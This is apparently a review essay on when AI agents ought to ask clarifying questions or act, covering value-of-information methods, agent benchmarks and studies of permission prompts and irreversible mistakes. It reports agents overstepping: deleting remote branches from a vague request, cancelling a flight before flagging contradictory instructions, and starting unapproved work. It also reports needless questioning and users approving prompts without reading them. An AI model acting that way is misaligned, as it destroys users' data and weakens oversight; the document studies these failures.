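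A fixed confidence threshold has a related problem. Suppose a question is worth asking only if the answer is worth more than 1, and the designer tells the assistant to act whenever it is at least 90% sure. When it is 95% sure, it permanently deletes the drafts without asking, although an answer would be worth 3. When it is 80% sure, it asks about a correctable deletion, although the answer would be worth only 0.6. The right threshold is about 98% for the permanent deletion and 67% for the correctable one, so no single threshold suits both. If the designer tunes the threshold on a mixture of tasks, the assistant will ask too often about small matters and too rarely about serious ones.

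Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that information gain is a special case of the value of information. An assistant would maximise information gain if its only reward were being sure of the person's intent, asking questions carried no penalty, and it learned nothing from its actions. This objective suits a researcher who wants to know what someone prefers, but an assistant also has a task to complete.

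*Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023) presents a robot that asks a person to choose between two actions whenever the expected value of the answer passes a threshold. In effect, the threshold sets how valuable an answer must be to justify interrupting the person. The paper compares this robot with other methods, including one that asks whenever the robot is very uncertain how good its best action is. In a driving simulation where people could differ in their preferred lane, speed and following distance, the robot that considered the answer's value scored higher than the uncertainty-based method and asked fewer questions. Participants in a study using the simulation also preferred its questions and driving to those of the other methods.

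The robot could calculate the value of an answer because it had only five actions and a set of tasks it had trained on. An assistant that works in ordinary language has no such list of tasks or actions.

### How REVOIR compares asking with acting

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' method, called REVOIR, uses a language model to supply the missing parts. It runs while the assistant is working and needs no training. In the version that answers questions, it goes through these steps at each turn:

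1. The model reads the conversation and writes down five possible intents. It scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits what the person has said. REVOIR then rescales the scores so that they add up to one, and uses them as weights.
2. The model drafts an answer to the request. It scores the draft against each possible intent, and the weighted average is the immediate value of acting. If the person can correct the assistant, REVOIR also simulates a correction for each intent, updates the weights and estimates how good a second attempt would be. It adds this, minus the cost of the correction, in proportion to the chance that the person will need to correct the first attempt.
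3. The model drafts five clarifying questions. For each question, REVOIR simulates the reply that someone with each intent would give, updates the weights and estimates the value of acting on the new belief. It averages the results and subtracts the cost of reading the question and writing the reply.
4. If the best question is worth more than acting now, the assistant asks it. Otherwise, the assistant acts.

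In the folder example, suppose a right result scores 1 and a wrong one 0 on REVOIR's scale. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, deleting scores 0.8 if the conversation ends there. Asking scores 1 minus a penalty for the question, so the assistant asks if the penalty is less than 0.2.

If the person can correct a wrong first attempt, and the correction lowers the score by 0.1, the final score is still 0.9. REVOIR estimates the chance of a correction as one minus the largest weight, which here is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Acting therefore has an expected score of 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98, so a question is worth asking only if it lowers the score by less than 0.02. This limit is the chance of being wrong multiplied by the loss from being wrong. It is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 without a correction and 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 with one.

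The person can set the penalty for asking a question. In the question-answering test, the penalty depended on word budgets, such as 100 words for a message from the assistant and 50 for a reply. A message within its budget had no penalty, and the penalty rose to 1 for a message twice as long as its budget. The burden of a question also depends on how it is worded, which a word count only partly captures.

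The weights are the weakest part of this calculation. If a language model scores "delete" 8 out of 10 and "archive" 6, rescaling turns those scores into probabilities of 57% and 43%, but nothing ensures that people who make such requests want deletion 57% of the time. When deletion is permanent, whether the assistant should ask can depend on whether the probability is 95% or 99%, and a score out of ten is a crude way to tell them apart.

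### Testing REVOIR on ambiguous questions

The first test used 2,000 ambiguous questions, each with several valid readings and a reference answer for each reading. A language model played a person who meant one of those readings. Another model call scored the assistant's final answer from 0 to 1 against the reference answer for that reading. Human annotators agreed with the simulated person's decision on whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases, and with the scoring in 41 of 57.

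In one version, the conversation ended as soon as the assistant answered. In the other, the person could correct the answer. The researchers compared REVOIR with a version that valued information gain instead of a better answer, and with one that kept asking until its entropy fell below a tuned threshold. With a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, the best results were:

| Method | Score when the answer is final | Questions | Score when the person can correct | Questions and corrections |
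|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR | 0.55 | 5.6 | 0.57 | 3.6 |
| Information gain | Below 0.54 | Up to 9 | 0.58 | 6.9 |
| Entropy threshold | Lowest of the three | About 4 | Below 0.57 | Up to 12 |

Information gain produced slightly better answers when the person could correct them, but it needed nearly twice as many exchanges. Someone who finds answering questions effortless might prefer it. According to Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, REVOIR scores best overall in this setting once the penalty for each question or correction exceeds about 0.002 on the scoring scale. With a larger model, GPT-5.4-mini, both competing methods came close to REVOIR's score when the answer was final, but they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

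REVOIR was also the only method tested on the small model that needed fewer total exchanges when corrections were allowed. It acted earlier and let the person correct it if necessary. The other methods asked more questions than before and also received corrections.

The differences in score are small, partly because there was little room for improvement. Answering immediately scored about 0.50 to 0.56, and even an agent that paraphrased the reference answer scored only about 0.62. REVOIR's main benefit in this test is that it bothers the person less.

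The researchers also tested ordinary reasoning models, which decide for themselves whether to ask. They ran GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the "low" setting, it asked very few questions, and its answers didn't steadily improve. Other reasoning models showed a similar trend. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the models use the extra effort to improve their answer to the question as they have interpreted it. An assistant can't determine which interpretation the person has in mind just by reasoning longer, so a higher effort setting is unlikely to solve this problem.

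### Testing it on household tasks

In the second test, a simulated household assistant prepared food and drinks for someone with hidden preferences, such as "use non-dairy milk" or "serve beverages first". The text-based simulation contained more than 230 objects. The score was the share of the person's preferences that the final result satisfied.

REVOIR satisfied 58.8% of preferences for people whose profiles the model had seen as examples, and 56.0% for new people. The strongest trained alternative, which had learned when to ask by imitating a model that knew the preferences, satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Without any example profiles, REVOIR satisfied 51.5% and 49.5% for the same two groups, about the same as an assistant that always asked, but with roughly one eleventh of the questions.

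With example profiles, REVOIR did about 6 percentage points better than the assistant that always asked, even though it asked far fewer questions, so much of the gain probably came from how it used the answers. It kept a separate estimate for each preference and updated the estimates after every reply, which the researchers found helped substantially. A builder who adopts only the comparison between asking and acting may therefore see a smaller improvement.

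The results also show how much is left to learn. Even at its best, REVOIR left about four in ten preferences unsatisfied.

### Limits of the method

No real people took part in either test. REVOIR predicted replies in the question-answering test with a different model from the one that played the person, and the results held up when the simulated person was inattentive. But people can also forget what they wanted, contradict themselves or leave halfway through. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues say testing with real users is an important next step.

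The worst result in either test was a failure to help, because a wrong answer scored near zero and an unsatisfied preference didn't count. The theory allows the designer to add a penalty for a wrong action, but the question-answering test penalized only the length of messages. The results therefore show that REVOIR can reduce the number of questions when mistakes do little harm, but not that it would ask reliably before an action like the permanent deletion, where a single misjudged probability could lose the drafts.

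REVOIR also looks only one step ahead. It assumes that the assistant will act right after the next answer, so it can undervalue a question that is useful only in combination with another. Suppose deleting the drafts of a contract is worth 10 if the client has signed the contract and has a copy of it, and −50 otherwise. Each condition independently holds with probability 0.7, and the only alternative is to leave the drafts alone.

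If the assistant asks only about the signature and the answer is yes, deleting the drafts has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 50 = −8, so it would leave them alone. It would do the same after a no, so a one-step method assigns the question no value and never asks it. But if the assistant is willing to ask both questions, it can delete the drafts safely with probability 0.49, which gives an expected value of 4.9. If each question subtracts 1 and the assistant asks the second only after a yes, the questions reduce this value by 1.7 on average, leaving a gain of 3.2.

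The third limitation is that REVOIR doesn't fully combine asking questions with making partial progress. In the household test, it asked all its questions before committing to a plan, while the methods it was compared with could alternate between asking and acting. A file assistant would often do better to read the folder before asking, since reading takes none of the person's time and can answer some questions. It could find that all but two drafts are already in the archive, then ask only about those two.

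### What agents do without such a method

Most agents don't explicitly estimate how useful an answer would be. *AgentAbstain* tests how well they judge when to act by giving them pairs of tasks that differ only in one change to the request, the tools or the surroundings. The agent should go ahead with one task because it has everything it needs, and should refuse or ask on the other because something is missing, ambiguous, contradictory or risky. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets half the tasks right, but never both tasks in a pair.

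The test has 263 pairs in 42 simulated workplaces. Seventeen models attempted each task once:

| | Should act | Should refuse or ask | Both tasks in a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

The models' more common error was acting when they should have held back. All except Claude Opus 4.7 did better on the tasks where they should act. They did best when a tool was missing or broken, getting both halves of such pairs right 61% of the time, compared with 40% when information was missing, ambiguous or conflicting, as in the folder example. The study predates the models released in the second half of 2026, so current agents may do better.

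Under the rule, an agent should be more willing to stop when a mistake would do more damage. The models showed almost no sign of this. They held back correctly on 58.5% of the tasks that involved changing something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and on 61.8% of those that asked only for a report or analysis. In their final messages, they refused or asked for clarification on 63% and 62% of these tasks, respectively.

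Some agents also checked too late. On one travel task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Asking after the cancellation is much less useful because the person's answer can no longer save the original seat. In tasks where the problem appeared only during the work, the models had already seen the warning sign in 74% of the runs where they wrongly went ahead. In those runs, showing the agent more information would have helped only if it changed what the agent did next.

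The opposite error, asking needlessly, is harder to measure in this test. The models failed about one in five of the tasks where they should have acted, but that figure includes both needless questions and ordinary failures to finish the job. Holding back can also be unhelpful. In 17.8% of the runs where the agent should have refused or asked, it took no harmful action but never clearly told the user that anything was wrong.

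Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, show more directly what needless questions do. They gave a customer-service agent vague requests in a simulated shop and a simulated airline. After each of the agent's tool calls, a second, smaller model decided whether to ask the customer a question. The researchers compared the original version of this model with several trained ones:

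| Model that asks the questions | Average success | Clarifications per task | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4% | 0 | 24.2 |
| Untrained | 14.9% | 4.2 | 28.1 |
| Trained to ask questions that a judge rated highly | 13.2% | 2.9 | 29.6 |
| Trained for information gain | 17.8% | 1.3 | 25.1 |

The untrained model asked more than four questions per task, but the agent did no better. Training on the judge's ratings made the results worse, which suggests that a question can look sensible without helping the agent.

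The successful version received a reward for each question based on how much the reply raised the probability of the customer's true goal. It received zero reward if it stayed silent. During training, the simulated customer revealed details only when a question was specific and relevant, so a vague request for more information earned little.

This improved success by 2.4 percentage points, or about two more of the 115 shop tasks and one or two more of the 50 airline tasks. Deng and colleagues report an average gain of 3.7% across agents built on five models. The gains are modest, and the agent still failed most tasks in the comparison above, so missing information was evidently not its only difficulty.

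The success of information gain here is consistent with the case against it. In these tasks, most of what the customer had in mind, such as which item to exchange, probably affected whether the agent succeeded, so learning the goal was nearly the same as improving the result. The reward would still be the same for a question about a refund as for one about the wording of a greeting if both revealed the same amount of information. The agent also asked its questions after a tool call, which is fine if the call only looked up an order but too late if it cancelled one.

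### Developers' guidance on asking

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, includes an example of a vague request much like the folder one. A user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. OpenAI told its models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate", and to take extra care with actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file. These instructions cover the chance of being wrong and the harm that could result, but leave the model to decide how to weigh them against the inconvenience of asking.

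OpenAI replaced that version on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that its models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment where their instructions don't cover a situation. Mowshowitz (2026) compares the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. When a request is ambiguous, the model should cover the different readings if it can. It should seek clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative, and check with people who might not endorse their own request on reflection.

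Instead of asking or guessing, an assistant can respond to several readings of a request. This works well for a factual question, because the assistant can answer both versions in a few lines. It works less well for the drafts, because the assistant can't both keep and permanently delete them. The closest it can come is to start with the work that both readings require.

Mowshowitz also quotes a new rule that the model should treat side effects as real unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or test. Without this rule, an assistant that saw a 90% chance that the folder was part of a test would lower its expected loss from deleting the drafts from 12 to 1.2. Asking, which carries a loss of 2, would then no longer seem worthwhile. If the assistant treats the effects as real, the expected loss from deleting stays at 12.

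OpenAI also lowered the authority of its general rule on controlling side effects, so a user can now explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets this change, but it fits the idea that the person decides how bad a mistake would be for them. However, a mistake may also affect others.

Anthropic describes an incident from its internal log in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of development in a code project). The agent listed the branches on the remote server, selected some by matching a pattern and issued a command to delete them. Anthropic now has an "auto mode" designed to block such actions. It says this one should be blocked because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible and destructive, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. This reasoning is close to the rule, since it considers both a real chance of error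 and a large loss.

Claude Code's default permissions are simpler. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* describes an agent that can read files in its directory freely but must ask before it changes any code or system. The agent's confidence makes no difference. If a change is 99% likely to be right and the person could undo it with 3 units of effort, asking saves only 0.03 units on average, which is less than the effort the approval request takes. Users can avoid this by granting lasting permission for some actions. But a fixed requirement still works when the agent is confident and wrong.

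In *Proceed Without Asking*, elliotmilco complains that Claude Code kept over-interpreting requests and starting work that nobody had approved. When questioned, the agent produced text that it said was part of its instructions, telling it to go ahead with reversible actions that followed from the request and to stop only for destructive ones or real changes of scope. This is a single account, and an agent's report of its instructions may be inaccurate. But the complaint points to a real weakness in dividing actions into reversible and destructive. Suppose a correction is three times as much trouble for the user as a question. If the assistant has only a 0.5 chance of being right, going ahead causes 1.5 times as much trouble on average as asking. An assistant that often misreads its user should therefore ask about some reversible actions too.

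Models also don't always follow written guidance. When OpenAI measured how well its models followed the Model Spec overall, the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s. In the office tasks described earlier, models often acted on ambiguous requests despite an instruction to ask. A builder can therefore have the file system require confirmation for permanent deletions, and let the model decide whether to ask before actions that are easy to correct.

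## Choosing questions that people can answer

An assistant can be unsure about what the person wants or about the state of the world. In the folder example, only the person can say whether they want the old drafts deleted or archived. But the assistant can check for itself whether a colleague edited one of them yesterday. If it asked the person instead, they would have to guess or look it up.

### Asking the person or checking the files

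In *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted 19,022 events from a simulated customer-service test by the kind of information the agent lacked. In 89.1% of them, the agent lacked information about the world, such as the state of an order or an airline's rules, and in 10.9% it lacked information about the user. The split will differ in other kinds of work, but an agent that can only ask will often bother people for facts it could look up, such as a ticket number already in the booking system.

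Their system, PROUR, measures the two kinds of doubt separately. A language model makes several independent guesses at the user's goal, and for each guess it estimates how likely each next action would be. If the guesses lead to different actions, the agent is unsure about the user. If one guess still leaves several actions plausible, it is unsure about the world. Let pₖ be the action probabilities under guess k, p̄ their average over all the guesses, and H the entropy:

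doubt about the world = average of H(pₖ)

doubt about the user = H(p̄) − average of H(pₖ)

Suppose the assistant's guesses split evenly between "delete" and "archive", and the drafts could be in either of two subfolders:

| What the assistant doesn't know | Doubt about the user, in bits | Doubt about the world, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to delete or archive | 1 | 0 |
| Which subfolder holds the drafts | 0 | 1 |
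| Both | 1 | 1 |

If the first number is above a threshold, PROUR asks the user. If only the second is too high, it looks for evidence with tools that can't change anything. If neither is too high, it acts. It asks before looking for evidence because what to look up may depend on what the user wants.

Too few guesses can leave out a possibility, as with the robot that planned for the worst case. If the assistant makes five guesses and its belief in "delete" is 0.8, all five will agree about 33% of the time, and it will then have no reason to ask.

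Li and colleagues tested PROUR with simulated users in the same simulated shop and airline as the earlier work on information gain. It completed 28.2% of tasks on average, against 23.6% for the best earlier method and 17.4% for the agent alone. A version that could only ask the user reached 25.2%, and one that could only look things up reached 22.9%. The advantage over asking alone is small, about three more of the 115 shop tasks and one or two more of the 50 airline tasks. With a stronger agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, PROUR raised the success rate from 37.1% to 48.2%.

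Making several guesses at every step is slow. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026), the model instead reports two numbers with each action, one for its confidence in the action and one for how incomplete the request seems. The agent asks a question when the second number passes a threshold. The tests removed details from half the tasks and scored agents on F1, which falls when an agent misses a needed question or asks a needless one. In simulated household tasks, the average F1 across five models was 73% higher than with a single confidence number. But F1 records only whether the agent asked, so a useless question about an ambiguous task still counts as a success. The method also depends on the model's own reports, and Matsnev notes that agents tend to be overconfident.

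### What different questions reveal and demand

*Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* (Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz, 2010) studied how people respond to a robot's questions. Twenty-four people taught a humanoid robot called Simon to recognise arrangements of paper shapes, such as a "house" with a pink triangle above a square. The robot asked no questions in one session. In the others, it asked after every example, only when set conditions were met, or only when the person invited questions.

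When the robot asked no questions, only six of the 24 people taught it the concept exactly, and people tended to overestimate how much it had learned. All three kinds of questioning gave better results, with no significant difference between them. But everyone taught the silent robot first, so practice may explain part of the improvement. When Cakmak and colleagues made participants choose between a robot that asked under set conditions and one that waited to be invited, two thirds preferred the one that waited. Constant questions made teaching easy, but several people felt they had only a minor role.

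Cakmak and Thomaz compared kinds of questions in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions* (2012). They first had 12 people learn simple tasks from videos and ask whatever they liked. About 82% of the questions were about a feature of the task, such as whether the top piece had to be green. Another 14% were about whether an action was right, and 4% were requests for a demonstration. Overall, 81% of the questions needed only a yes or no.

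In a second study, 18 people taught Simon to pour cereal, salt a salad and pour a drink. The robot asked two scripted questions about each skill:

| What the robot did | Time to ask | Time to answer | People who thought it smartest | People who thought it easiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performed the action and asked if it was right | 14.1 s | 3.3 s | 3 | 10 |
| Asked for a demonstration from a new starting point | 7.4 s | 24.1 s | 2 | 3 |
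| Asked about one feature | 9.6 s | 7.2 s | 13 | 5 |

Only the ranking for smartness was statistically significant, and each kind of question was paired with a different skill. The feature questions also confused a few people, which raised the average answer time from the 4.1 seconds measured without those cases.

A person can quickly say whether an action was right, but the robot has to perform the action first. Cakmak and Thomaz point out that a wrong attempt can spill cereal. For the same reason, a file assistant shouldn't delete drafts and then ask whether that was correct. It can instead show what the folder would look like afterwards. A yes-or-no answer can also leave out a condition. One participant answered yes, then explained in the survey that this was true only for a full box of cereal.

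For the folder, the main choices look like this:

| Form | Example | What the answer reveals | What it demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | "What should happen to the old drafts?" | Possibly a goal the designer never listed | Thinking of the options and putting them into words |
| Choice between two behaviours | "Which of these two folders looks right?" | At most one bit, without the reason | Comparing two results |
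| Request for a demonstration | "Could you sort the first five?" | Several preferences at once | Doing part of the job |
| Question about one feature | "Does it matter if a colleague is still editing a draft?" | Whether that feature counts | Understanding the feature and judging it in general |

People can easily choose between two options, but their choice can be hard to interpret. If one version of the folder has archived drafts and new file names, and the other has neither, the person's choice doesn't show which difference decided it. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018) therefore added a question about features to each comparison. In simulation and with real users, the robots learned more from fewer questions, and their behaviour matched people's preferences better.

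Asking a few feature questions first can also make later questions more useful. In *Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries* (2021), three such questions, asked to rule out irrelevant inputs, considerably sped up learning for all nine concepts tested. The experiments still used between 100 and 1,000 further queries. That is far more than anyone would answer for a file assistant, so it has even more reason to rule out irrelevant inputs first.

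### Aiming at what the teacher left out

People who teach by example pay attention to only some aspects of what they demonstrate. Suppose someone shows a robot arm how to carry a mug of coffee, keeping it away from a laptop but paying little attention to how close it passes to people. A robot that treats every aspect of the demonstration as equally reliable will draw a mistaken conclusion about how close the mug should pass to people, and will have to use its first questions to correct it.

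Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, use the robot's knowledge of what the teacher neglected to choose its questions. The method has four steps:

1. The robot sorts the features of the task into well taught, neglected and irrelevant. It uses a test from the group's earlier work, based on variance in the teaching data, to find the neglected ones. A language model picks out the irrelevant ones, such as distance from an apple on the table.
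2. It rewrites its belief about how much each feature matters. It keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards what it inferred about the neglected ones, and assumes that the irrelevant ones have almost no weight.
3. It picks the pair of movements whose comparison should reduce its uncertainty most. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about the neglected features, so the two movements will usually differ there.
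4. It tells the person which feature it is unsure about and asks them to concentrate on that when choosing.

The robot interprets the choice between movements A and B with this formula:

P(the person chooses A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ βᵢwᵢ(Aᵢ − Bᵢ)))

Here wᵢ is the weight of feature i, Aᵢ and Bᵢ are its values in the two movements, and βᵢ is how much attention the person pays to it. After an explanation, the robot sets βᵢ to zero for every feature the explanation didn't mention. If A and B are equally close to people, and distance from people is the only neglected feature, the formula gives one half for any weights, so the robot learns nothing from the answer.

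The simulations used two scenes, one with a stove and one with a laptop, and ten demonstrations in which the teacher neglected one or two features. The robot was scored on how good its preferred movements were under the true reward. Averaged over all 20 combinations of neglected features, the new starting belief beat the standard method by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain, 30.8%, came after four questions in the stove scene, when the teacher had neglected both the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at them.

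Twelve people then tried four versions of the robot, with the new or the standard starting belief and with or without explanations. They answered ten questions in each of two tasks. The new belief and the explanations each significantly improved what the robot learned, and combining them helped more than the sum of their separate effects. Explanations also made the questions easier and their purpose clearer, and lowered the reported workload. Participants didn't feel significantly better able to express what the robot needed to learn, and showed no clear preference among the four versions.

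This is good evidence for asking about what earlier teaching missed, but Merker and colleagues made the problem easier by giving the robot the correct list of neglected features and by telling participants which goals to pursue instead of asking for their own. In the simulations, a robot that wrongly classed a well-taught feature as neglected discarded useful information and started at a disadvantage.

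Explanations can also narrow people's attention too much. When only one feature was neglected in the simulations, the benefit of explanations peaked after a few questions and then declined, because the answers no longer showed how to balance that feature against the others. One participant wasn't sure how much priority to give the feature. A builder could name the feature in the first few questions and then ask people to judge the whole result.

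Choosing between movements takes less physical effort than guiding a robot's arm. On a standard workload scale, participants rated the physical demand of choosing at 3.8, while a separate group who gave corrective demonstrations rated theirs at 31.7. Overall workload didn't differ significantly, so choosing may be no less tiring mentally. Those who chose judged simulated movements because letting a real arm try arbitrary ones would have been unsafe.

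### Answers given without much thought

All these methods assume that people consider the question. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for safe commands, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. A better test is whether people stop dangerous commands. According to Hyrax, a software website that summarised Anthropic's figures, testers caught only 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is what one would expect if people stop reading the prompts, although Anthropic published its comparison to support a product that replaces most of them with an automatic check.

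At that rate, approval offers little protection. Suppose the assistant starts with a belief of 0.8 that the person wants the drafts deleted, and proposes deleting them. The person approves every deletion they want but catches only 13.6% of those they don't. The proposal is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.864 × 50 = −0.64, which is worse than doing nothing. If the person always read the proposal, it would be worth 8.

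The approval is also weak evidence of what the person wants, since it raises the belief in "delete" only from 0.80 to 0.82. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, similarly warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving. An assistant shouldn't treat a long run of approvals as a sign that the person increasingly trusts its judgment.

People report different levels of care when working with AI. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), an online study of clarifying questions, 143 of 180 participants said they always or often compared options and checked details. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. The two studies' questions differed, and someone may check a finished answer but ignore a request to run a command.

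Uninformative prompts are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. Automatic approval contributed to 80, and uninformative prompts to 31. A prompt often shows a command instead of its effect. "Run setup.py?" looks routine, but the person can't tell from it what the script will do. A useful request would describe the effect, including whether the person can get the files back.

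Another remedy is to ask for a rule that covers many actions, such as "only send emails to addresses at our company". The system tested in *Options, Not Clicks* made this easier, and people granted permissions with such limits 3.5 times as often as with ordinary prompts. Hyrax also reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans. This may be because people read plans more carefully than individual prompts, or because plans are wrong more often.

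Even a careful answer may not describe a lasting preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reviews evidence that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, from whatever considerations come to mind. Sometimes they have no preference, and their answer depends on the wording or the order of the options. Someone who has never thought about how to sort a folder might pick "by date" because it comes first. The assistant should offer "either is fine" as an answer, and treat a quick choice on an unfamiliar matter as weak evidence of what the person wants. Before deleting something permanently, it could describe the consequences and ask again in different words.

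### One batch or several interruptions

An assistant that asks all its questions at the start interrupts the person only once, before it has built anything on a wrong assumption. This suits long jobs. In *IntentRL*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to question users before a research task that might run for half an hour. During training, a message earned the full score for format if it asked one question, half if it asked two and nothing if it asked more. The agent also lost points for repeated or irrelevant questions. In tests with simulated users, it did better than the clarification steps built into commercial research tools.

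Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how quickly answers lose their value. They removed a detail from each of 84 task descriptions and supplied it at a fixed point in the work, whether or not the agent had asked. The point was a percentage of the steps an agent normally needed with full instructions. These are the chances that at least one of three attempts succeeded:

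| Missing detail | Never supplied | At 10% | At 50% | At 90% | Known from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, in short tool-use tasks | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Data source, in short tool-use tasks | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Goal, in code repairs | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Data source, in code repairs | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

In the short tasks, learning the goal 10% of the way through helped greatly, but learning it halfway through hardly helped at all. Information about the data source was less valuable early on, but its value fell more gradually. Late answers still helped in the code repairs, although the paper's abstract states that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. Each row covers only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model. The safest conclusion is that an assistant should ask about the goal at the beginning.

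The agents didn't ask at that point on their own. In 300 further sessions, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 52% of them, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models may behave differently.

Asking about all the smaller details at the start can waste the person's time on questions that never matter. Suppose there are five details, each interruption takes 2 minutes, and each answer takes 1 more. Asking about all five at once takes 2 + 5 = 7 minutes. If the assistant instead asks about each detail only when it matters, and each has a 30% chance of mattering, it asks 1.5 questions on average, which takes 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 minutes. Asking all at once is better only if each detail has more than about a 47% chance of mattering. This assumes that a later answer is just as useful, so the assistant should ask at the start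 about anything that could lead to a permanent loss, regardless of how likely it is to matter.

An assistant should save questions that can wait for a natural break. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026) recorded 229 interventions by a coding assistant over five days. Developers were most receptive when they had finished a piece of work and were about to save it to the project's history. They dismissed 62% of the interventions that came after they had declined one of the assistant's edits.

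The assistant can often keep working while it waits for an answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models an agent that can search its records, ask the person or get on with work that doesn't depend on the answer. In one example, the missing detail has an even chance of being in the records and the person is available half the time. An agent with nothing else to do should search first, but one with a step of other work left should ask immediately and do that step while the person answers. If the person is away, it should search, and withdraw the question if it finds the detail. Asking first raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%, but the job finishes sooner, and in this example the time saved outweighs the extra demand on the person.

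When several agents share one person, each question also delays the others. Wang and colleagues prove that scoring each task separately can't always identify the right question to answer first. An urgent question may have to wait if the agent asking it is likely to find the answer itself while the person helps another agent that can't. Their method for coordinating the agents reduced the combined penalty for delays, searches and questions by 18% to 31% on average compared with three standard rules. They assume that every answer is correct, so their model doesn't account for a tired person who has begun to approve everything.

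## Learning when some mistakes cannot be repaired

Even an assistant that asks good questions will sometimes act on a wrong guess. If it deletes the only copy of a contract, it will learn of the mistake too late to recover the file, so it has to find out which actions to avoid without trying them.

### Why a falling average isn't enough

Most learning algorithms try unfamiliar actions. Theorists usually call an algorithm successful if its average regret per step approaches zero as it runs longer. An algorithm that makes 100 serious mistakes in its first 10,000 steps and 1,000 in its first million can pass this test, because its error rate has dropped from 1% to 0.1%.

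Liaw and Plaut point out in *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) that nearly all of this theory assumes the agent can recover from any error. Some models limit how bad a single step can be. Others return the agent to the start after each attempt, or assume it can get from any situation to any other. Under any of these assumptions, trying everything is a reasonable way to learn, because later gains make up for early losses.

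Small risks of a mistake that cannot be repaired add up over many steps. If each step has a 0.999 chance of avoiding such a mistake, the chance of making none in 1,000 steps is 0.999^1000, or about 0.37.

| Chance of safety per step | Over 100 steps | Over 1,000 steps | Over 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00005 |
| 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 0.99999 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

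The steps of a long job also depend on each other. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) describes how an agent that makes an unverified assumption at step two builds its later steps on that assumption. An early guess can therefore make the later steps riskier.

### A model with a mentor

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) builds this multiplication into the agent's goal. It defines a catastrophe as any harm that nobody can repair, including a serious medical error. At each step, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. An action's payoff is the probability that it avoids catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The agent tries to maximise the product of these payoffs, which is its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe.

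Multiplying an agent's chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step can reveal a danger that averaging them hides. Suppose one agent has a 0.999 chance of avoiding catastrophe at each of 1,000 steps, while another is perfectly safe at 999 steps and certain to cause a catastrophe at the remaining one. Both average 0.999, but the product is 0.37 for the first agent and 0 for the second.

Regret here is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want total regret, not just the average per step, to approach zero as the planned number of steps grows. An agent with a longer job must therefore be more careful from the start.

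The agent never observes its payoffs and learns only from the mentor. Hidden payoffs are realistic because people see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. An assistant that has permanently deleted 100 folders without a complaint can't tell whether each deletion carried no risk or a one-in-a-thousand risk.

To avoid asking about every folder, the agent needs to apply the mentor's advice to similar cases. The model calls this local generalization. Suppose the mentor showed the agent what to do in an earlier situation. If the agent copies that action now instead of taking the one the mentor would choose now, its chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most:

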